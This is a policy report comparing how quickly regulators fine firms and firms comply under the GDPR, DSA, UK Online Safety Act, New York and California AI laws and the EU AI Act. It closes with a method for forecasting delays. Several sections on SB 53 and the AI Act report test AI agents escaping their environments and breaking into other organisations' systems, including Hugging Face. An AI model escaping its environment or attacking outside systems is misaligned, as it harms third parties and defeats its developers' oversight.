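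Three days after settling that part, the Commission issued its preliminary findings on scam adverts, in proceedings that also began in April 2024. Meta faces a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms those findings. Temu, X and AliExpress received their fines 10, 17 and 13 months after their preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on scam adverts would come between October 2027 and spring 2028.

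The Commission's log has no entries for appeals or payments, so it does not show how much of the €870 million in fines firms have paid. Large platforms are willing to go to court over less. Euronews reported that by March 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five cases against the fees they pay for the Commission's supervision.

### Quick British fines that mostly go unpaid

Ofcom opened its first investigation in April 2025, less than a month after the duties on illegal content began. By 13 October, when it fined 4chan for the first time, it had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025). GRC Report puts the total at more than 100 services after 18 months.

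The case against Fapello, a pornography site, took about as long as the one against 4chan. Ofcom opened its investigation on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications opened investigation into Fapello's compliance with age assurance obligations*). *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'* (McGrady, 2026) reported the fine on 9 July 2026, eight months after the investigation opened and almost a year after the duty to check ages began.

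The fines have been far below the Act's maximum. Slaughter and May report that the fifth fine, for missing age checks, was £800,000. Ofcom (2026) announced a fine of £1.35 million against 8579 LLC in its March bulletin. Several firms also failed to answer Ofcom's questions. Antoniou describes two cases in which Ofcom punished both missing age checks and unanswered questions, and added daily penalties for firms that still did not comply.

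Some investigations changed what sites do. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000 and reported that the provider had introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom has also closed cases after providers took steps to leave the UK market. Either way, British children are less likely to reach the site, even if the company never pays a fine.

Most providers fined under the *Online Safety Act* have not paid. In a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October 2026, Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, wrote that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, on 11 providers. Two of them had paid fines totalling £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount imposed. The proportion was about the same in April, when Hoddinott and Storey reported that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 out of more than £3 million.

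Much of this is due to where the companies are based. By the end of June 2026, according to its own figures, Ofcom had imposed £6.1 million in fines on nine companies that were outside the UK or did not say where they were based. If a company has no assets in Britain, the regulator may have to find its owners and property abroad, then persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Griffiths wrote that some companies had deliberately organised themselves to make this difficult.

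Ofcom's strongest power doesn't help it collect unpaid fines either. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a site, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. A company can therefore avoid such an order by blocking British visitors, even if it ignores its fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could let Ofcom seek these orders for non-payment alone.

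Ofcom has only recently begun investigating the largest firms. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*), followed by cases against TikTok in July and Pornhub's owner in September. On 6 October, it began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). Griffiths expects bigger companies to be more likely to pay fines, partly because they usually have British assets that Ofcom could seize.

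Ofcom also gets results from large firms without opening a case. In October 2026, X submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content flagged by users, according to Ofcom (2026).

### Why the delays differ

| | GDPR | DSA | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first powers to first fine | Under 8 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| Length of cases that ended in a fine for breaching main duties | 8 months (Google) and 55 months (Meta), from complaint | 19, 24 and 28 months, from opening | 8 and 9 months, from opening |
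| Firms fined | All sizes | Very large platforms | Mostly small services |
| Payment | Many large fines uncollected during appeals | No public figures in the Commission's log | 2 of 11 firms had paid |

The British cases were easier to prove than the Commission's case against Temu. Anyone can visit a pornography site and see whether it asks for proof of age, and Ofcom knows whether a firm has answered its letter. Temu had carried out a risk assessment, so the Commission had to show that it was not good enough. That required evidence about what was for sale on the site and an argument about what a competent assessment would have found.

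The firms also differed. A small foreign site that ignores the regulator gives it little to rebut, so the case ends quickly, but the regulator may never collect the fine. A large platform can afford to dispute each finding, which can prolong the case, but it will probably have to pay because it has offices and revenue where the regulator can act.

The number of regulators involved matters most under the GDPR, where authorities in other countries can object to the lead regulator's draft. Under the DSA, the Commission alone enforces the largest platforms' duties on systemic risks, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains. All three DSA fines came faster than the decisions in the Meta and TikTok privacy cases, but each still took more than a year and a half. Contested cases are therefore slow even when regulators in different countries don't have to agree.

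Staffing probably played a part, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes. In 2024 the Commission hired 51 people to work on the DSA and opened seven of its 16 proceedings, so it was recruiting investigators while the first cases were already under way.

Ofcom's and the Commission's investigations into X over Grok, its AI chatbot, will allow a fairer comparison, because they concern the same company and began only two weeks apart. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its case in October 2026. By early November, more than nine months after opening its investigation, the Commission had listed no preliminary findings.

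## What firms did under the first American AI laws

Three American laws already impose duties written specifically for AI. A New York City law makes employers audit their hiring software for bias. One California law makes AI developers summarise their training data, and another makes large developers publish safety frameworks. The leading AI developers published the documents California asks for, in most known cases by the deadline or soon after. Few New York employers published anything, and it is hard to tell how many of them broke the law.

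### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The city passed the law in 2021, and employers have needed audits since 5 July 2023 (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

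An audit compares how often the tool recommends people from each group. If it recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7 (35 percent divided by 50 percent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The compliance rate is unknown because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish. Compliance with the duty to publish an audit would be 5 percent if all 391 employers used a covered tool, 50 percent if 36 did, and 100 percent if only the 18 did.

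Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology supplier's guide, explains that the law covers a tool only if its score or recommendation "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Suppose two employers buy the same software to rank applicants. One automatically rejects the bottom half, so it needs an audit. The other shows the ranking to a recruiter, decides that the ranking is only one factor among many, and publishes nothing. A visitor to the second employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has software that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

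This discretion may also make the published audit results better than those of hiring software in general. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. An employer that expects a worse result has a reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has done little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). Some companies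 may account for several of the 17 instances, but the difference still suggests that the city's findings greatly understate the number of breaches.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list problems with how the department took complaints and note that it rarely looked for breaches itself. Relying on complaints works badly here. Applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Non-compliant employers leave out, among other things, the notice that would tell them.

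Fines start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Because the fine is small and detection is unlikely, an employer that considered only money would often save by delaying compliance. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the early counts may not reflect what happens in later years.

### California's training-data summaries

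California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The 12 required topics include the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The duty covers systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), so California, unlike the EU, gave older systems no extra time.

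OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted statements by the time Shen, Liu and colleagues reviewed the law, shortly after it took effect, in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's was short and named only broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google posted one similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to search, but acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every required topic.

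A vague summary may still be lawful. Before passing the bill, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the datasets' size as a range. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. Outsiders also have trouble checking the disclosures, because a model can learn from a book without reproducing its text.

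These companies are among the most closely watched in the industry. AB 2013 also applies to small developers, because it has no size threshold. No one seems to have counted how many of them have published a summary.

The law sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, and that California's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the duty.

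#### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the 12 topics are too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A supporting brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science &amp; Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label.

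In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law against xAI while the case continues, and criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). As the law firm Jones Walker points out, the judge ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

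A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, because the lower court has paused the main case until the appeal ends.

The duty remains in force during xAI's lawsuit, and California declined to rule out enforcing it against the company, according to PPC Land. xAI has formally complied despite suing, posting a disclosure that names broad groups of data, much as OpenAI's does. But uncertainty about the lawsuit gives every developer a reason to reveal as little as possible.

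### California's safety frameworks

Developers had much less time to prepare for SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

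Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law. It also states that no existing model reaches the computing threshold, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside estimates that a few already did in October 2025, including models from OpenAI and xAI. Even a numerical threshold can be difficult for outsiders to check, because they have to estimate how much computing power a developer used.

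#### How soon the frameworks appeared

Many developers had similar documents years before SB 53. AI companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had versions dated between April and September 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025), the latest a week before the governor signed the law. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026).

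Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the deadline (Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025)). xAI's framework is dated 30 December. OpenAI published a separate compliance document only in May 2026, according to the news site TensorFeed, but it may have met the deadline with its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which was already public.

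By July 2026 all five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, criticised some for lacking numerical risk thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Some of these gaps may be lawful. SB 53, for example, does not require independent audits.

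#### Whether developers followed them

SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that a developer follows its framework. Enforcement will therefore have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A developer that writes its own obligations can make a breach harder to prove by wording them loosely.

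In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and still comply with its reporting duty. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and later asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

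California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, 47 days after subpoenaing it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring.

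The state sued quickly, but a lawsuit only begins a court case, so the time it took can't be compared with the time regulators took to issue the European fines. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 itself in the law's first 11 months.

### Why some firms published sooner

| | Local Law 144 | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from enactment to application | At least 18 months | 15 months | 3 months |
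| Firms covered | Unknown number of employers | Developers of public generative AI, of any size | About five to eight |
| What decides whether a firm is covered | How much the tool influences a decision | Whether Californians can use the system | Revenue and computing power |
| Earlier voluntary practice | Apparently little | Limited, since developers often keep datasets secret | Twelve companies had safety policies |
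| Known publication | Audits from 18 of 391 employers | Summaries from at least four major developers | Frameworks from all five developers in the 2026 index |

Firms that had more time to prepare did not comply better. The developers covered by SB 53 had the least time but published the most complete documents, because they mostly had to adapt existing ones. They are also few and well known, so people would notice within days if one failed to publish a framework. New York's employers had at least six times as long, but nobody could easily tell which of them were required to have an audit.

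Three laws are too few to separate these influences properly. AB 2013 helps a little, because it binds some of the same developers as SB 53 but requires information they had mostly kept private. They still published documents, but several disclosed very little. This suggests that visibility is enough to make a firm publish a document, but that earlier practice has more effect on how much the document contains.

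Legislators' choices also explain part of the fast response to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state AI bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Firms will comply quickly with a law that requires what they already do, so the response to SB 53 is a poor guide to how fast they would adopt a practice they had resisted.

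xAI's conduct illustrates the difference. It completed its safety framework two days before the SB 53 deadline, while suing to avoid describing its training data under a law that took effect on the same day. The company argues that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals decide what to collect for their own models. A safety framework gives away much less.

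## What providers of general-purpose models have done so far under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act and California law both require developers to summarise their training data, but the leading developers complied with California's law first. In March 2026, seven months after the EU requirement took effect for new models, neither OpenAI nor Google had published an EU summary, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. California could enforce its law from the first day, but the European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026. Enforcement may not be the only reason for the difference, because California also requires less detail.

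### The duties and who can check them

The AI Act places some duties on providers of nearly all general-purpose models and others only on providers of models with "systemic risk". These models are so capable or influential that they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or by escaping human control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, a tenth of the threshold in California's safety law.

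| Duty | Models covered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents on the model and its development | All, except some open-source models | AI Office, on request |
| Information for firms that build products on the model | All, except some open-source models | Those firms and the AI Office |
| Copyright policy | All | AI Office, and the public if the provider publishes it |
| Summary of training content | All | Anyone |
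| Telling the Commission that a model has systemic risk | Systemic risk | Commission |
| Testing the model, and assessing and reducing its risks | Systemic risk | AI Office, and the public as far as the provider publishes its work |
| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities |
| Keeping the model secure | Systemic risk | AI Office |

The training summary is the only document on this list that every provider must make public. Providers draw up the technical documents so that the AI Office can request them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and they submit notifications and similar papers through EU SEND, a confidential platform. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a provider has excellent technical documents or none.

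Compliance with the summary requirement may be a poor guide to compliance with the other duties. Providers have a strong reason to publish the summary, because anyone can notice if it is missing. But it must include information that many developers want to keep secret, so they may have resisted publishing it more than other duties, such as writing a copyright policy.

### Counting the training summaries

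The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has searched for these summaries since the first months of the duty.

| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the January search as exhaustive. By then, several large developers had described their data in other ways. Google, for example, included a few lines in the document accompanying Gemini 3 Pro. The campaign group Open Future objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that such descriptions did not meet the AI Office's template, though it also considered the template too weak.

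AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) discusses summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. These leading developers therefore published their first summaries between March and early August, up to a year after the duty began and shortly before or just after the Commission gained the power to fine them.

This timing fits the idea that firms put off a duty while they face no risk of punishment, but doesn't prove it, because the Commission was also pressing providers informally. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said in August that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months.

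The number of summaries doubled from 39 in August to 80 in December, but the share of models with one barely changed, from 66 to 63 percent, because AI Accountability Lab also identified many more models that needed a summary (126, up from 59). The clearest change is among Chinese developers. In August the lab could find a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. Its current list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

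### Why 80 of 126 is not the compliance rate

Some of the 80 summaries cover models that don't need one yet. Microsoft published 20 of the 80, and at least 12 of those are for models it released before August 2025, such as Phi-1 from 2023. Summaries for these older models are not due until August 2027. Microsoft has complied early, but counting these summaries overstates how well providers are meeting the duty that already applies to them.

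The list of missing summaries may contain the same kind of error. It includes Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer launched in April 2025. If Writer offered the model in the EU then, its summary isn't due until 2027 either.

It is also unclear how many summaries a family of related models needs. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that if Sol is built on Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary unless the two differ significantly. Outsiders don't know how the two models are related. The question matters most for Google, which has 14 models on the missing list and has tended to publish one document for a broad family.

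In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the Chinese companies that had recently released models, and described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as comparable to the larger American models. None of these five companies is on either December list, even among those with missing summaries. If they sell models in the EU, the count of models that need a summary is too low.

The table shows how much these choices affect the rate. The last two rows each start from the second row, and the figure of ten extra Chinese models is hypothetical.

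| How to count | Summaries | Models that need one | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists as published | 80 | 126 | 63% |
| Without Microsoft's 12 older models | 68 | 114 | 60% |
| If Google's 14 missing models need no summary of their own | 68 | 100 | 68% |
| If ten unlisted Chinese models need one and have none | 68 | 124 | 55% |

Some summaries counted as missing may also exist without the lab having found them. Under the Act's guidance, providers should put the summary alongside the model's other documentation, but the lab found several only after a long manual search. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, where a novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI used a particular source of books is unlikely to find it.

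### How good the summaries are

The AI Office's template is a six-page form. Providers give general information about the model, then list the sources of its training data, including public datasets, licensed data, websites they copied, users' data and text generated by other AI models. Finally, they describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

Blankvoort and colleagues turned this form into 242 questions, of which 54, the largest group, cover the general information and 46 cover data the provider collected from websites. They score each part of the summary on six qualities and combine the results into two grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether readers can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it, such as by claiming their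 rights.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to small or publicly funded developers. A likely reason is that Pleias, a French start-up, and the Swiss AI Initiative set out to train on openly available data and to describe it, so a detailed summary reveals little they want to hide. Staff numbers cannot explain the grades, since Google has far more lawyers than Pleias.

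The low grades partly reflect gaps that a provider could easily fill. Most summaries name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not the edition the developer used. Each edition contains different pages, so a publisher can't check whether its articles were included. On the form, providers are asked to list the websites from which they collected data themselves, but in August the lab could not find any provider that had done so. Some companies, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. A website needs those names to block the crawlers.

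Some of the wording was also vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it did. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty.

Providers have a reasonable defence against some of this criticism. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" in scope rather than technically detailed, and in its notes on the template the AI Office tries to balance openness against trade secrets. The lab wrote the 242 questions itself, and neither the AI Office nor a court has adopted them as a test. A summary graded C could therefore be lawful. The defence is weaker where a provider left blank an item explicitly requested on the official form.

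The grades also cannot show whether a summary is true. The researchers can check whether two parts of a summary contradict each other, but they cannot compare the summary with the training data, so a developer that omitted an embarrassing dataset and described the rest clearly could get a good grade.

The Commission initially concentrated on providers that had published nothing. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Providers that published vague summaries may therefore have more time.

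### Signatories of the code and their safety frameworks

The voluntary code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all of it by the time the duties began in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

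The AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or found another way to comply, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU.

Signing the code doesn't seem to have made firms better at publishing training summaries. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed in full, but account for 24 of the 46 models listed as missing a summary. Meta and xAI, which did not sign in full, have none on the list. This is a weak test of the code, because the summary has a separate template and Google releases many more models than Meta. Still, a signature is not proof that a company has complied with the whole Act.

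Under the code's safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk are expected to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, but they don't generally have to publish all of it. Leading developers' published frameworks are weak evidence of the AI Act's effect, because several are older than the Act's duties, California also requires such frameworks, and Meta has one even though it rejected the code.

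Evidence on the quality of safety work is scarcer and less favourable. In October 2026 Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The experts were concerned that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on Euronews reporting. These concerns were about the industry in general and were not a finding that any one company had broken the law.

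### Requests for information since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers took effect. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

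In its requests, the Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models security and safety questions about how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission did not name the companies that received the August requests. Some reports listed OpenAI and Anthropic among them, but Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider, because it was already talking closely to some.

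These first letters were "simple" requests. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and may fine the company if it fails to reply to that one. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build products on the models. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal, since outsiders can't see how most of the duties are working.

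#### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Officials quoted by Foo (2026) said both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. This suggests the companies were willing to report serious incidents quickly, at least when the incidents were likely to become news.

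The AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews coverage cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office's Scientific Panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October, and Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests in Dublin five days later.

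According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" to its requests (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the report is right, the first proceedings will begin four to six months after the AI Office gained its powers. The timing would be similar to that under the Digital Services Act, where the Commission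 opened its first case just under four months after the largest platforms' duties began.

Several campaign groups and researchers want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they urged EU leaders to support every available step, including fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, for example on how much computing power a developer used.

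### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model at that stage. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces this uncertainty to three definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a firm that places a model on the market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available for distribution or use in the EU. Together, these definitions suggest that a firm has no duties for a model it has never released.

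Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to say a firm had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. On this reading, legislators did not foresee the problem and would have to amend the law to fix it.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

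This comparison gives a reason to regulate the escape, but it doesn't settle what the law says. The definition depends on whether a firm made the model available, and a firm whose agents escape has not offered them to anyone. The Commission can support its position with at least one duty that begins before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen while the developer is still training it. Legislators therefore seem to have expected some oversight of unreleased models.

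Another possible argument does not depend on when a model reaches the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other advanced models in the EU and must assess the risks of those models regardless of what happens in their test environments.

Suppose a developer is testing a new model in May when the model's agents break into another company's network, and the developer releases the model in September. On Scannell's reading, the May incident is outside the Act, but the developer must take what it learned into account when it assesses the model for release. On the Commission's reading, the incident itself could lead to a fine. On Scannell's reading, the AI Office would have nothing to enforce for that model if the developer never released it.

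American states have partly addressed this gap. The Huxiu commentary notes that Illinois's new AI safety law refers explicitly to developing a model, but that the main disclosure duties in both Illinois and California still begin when a company deploys one.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine them took effect, even if the Act covered the tests. They disclosed the incidents in July. The Commission could avoid this argument by relying on what the companies did after 2 August, and its questions about how they have since changed their safety practices would help it do so.

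## How past delays are turned into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate when a firm will comply with a law, or when a regulator will fine it, by splitting the delay into stages, estimating the length of each from past cases and combining the estimates. The arithmetic is simple, but forecasters can easily leave out unfinished cases or count time twice when stages overlap.

### Splitting the delay into stages

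A firm's compliance date can be written as

*C* = max(*A*, *G* + *B*) + *D*

where "max" means the later of two dates and:

- *C* is the date when the firm complies
- *A* is the application date
- *G* is the date of the final guidance
- *B* is the time the firm then needs to build what the guidance requires
- *D* is any further delay the firm chooses, which is negative if it complies early

Suppose a law applies from 1 March 2028, the regulator publishes its final guidance on 1 December 2027, and a firm then needs eight months to build a system. The firm will finish on 1 August 2028, five months late, even if it never chooses to delay. If the guidance came out six months earlier, the firm could finish on 1 February, a month early. Publishing the guidance even sooner would not affect whether the firm met the deadline.

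Average building times can mislead because firms build their systems while they wait for the deadline. Suppose firms have three months between the guidance and the deadline, and half of them need one month to build while the other half need five. The average building time equals the three months available, but half the firms will still be two months late, because the time the faster firms have left over doesn't help the slower ones.

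The stages leading to a fine follow one another, so they can simply be added:

*F* = *P* + *O* + *T*

Here *F* is the date of the fine, *P* is the power date, *O* is the time until the regulator opens a case, and *T* is the time from opening to decision.

The two formulas are connected because a firm that expects a fine soon has less reason to delay. A forecaster who expects enforcement to speed up should therefore also shorten *D*.

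### Why finished cases give too short an average

The European Commission's three fines under the Digital Services Act came an average of 23.5 months after it opened proceedings. This average is too low to use as a forecast because it leaves out the slow cases that are still open. Statisticians call an open case "censored", meaning only its minimum duration is known.

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) introduced the standard way to include such cases. Its example is a test of how long items last. Of 100 items that start the test in 1955, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second. Another 1,000 start in 1956, and 750 fail within the year. At the end of 1956, the other 250 are still working, and nobody knows yet whether they will last a second year.

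If we ignore those 250 items, only 15 of the remaining 850 lasted two years, or less than 2 percent. Kaplan and Meier call this result absurd. They instead estimate the survival rate for each year separately. Across both groups, 280 of 1,100 items survived the first year, or 25.5 percent. Of the 30 items observed for a second year, half survived it. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 12.7 percent.

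The general formula applies the same idea at every moment when an event occurs:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*r*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*r*₂) × … for every event up to time *t*

For fines, *S*(*t*) is the estimated share of cases without a fine after *t* months. At each case age when a fine occurs, *d* is the number of cases fined and *r* is the number that had reached that age and could still have been fined. An open case counts in *r* only up to its current age.

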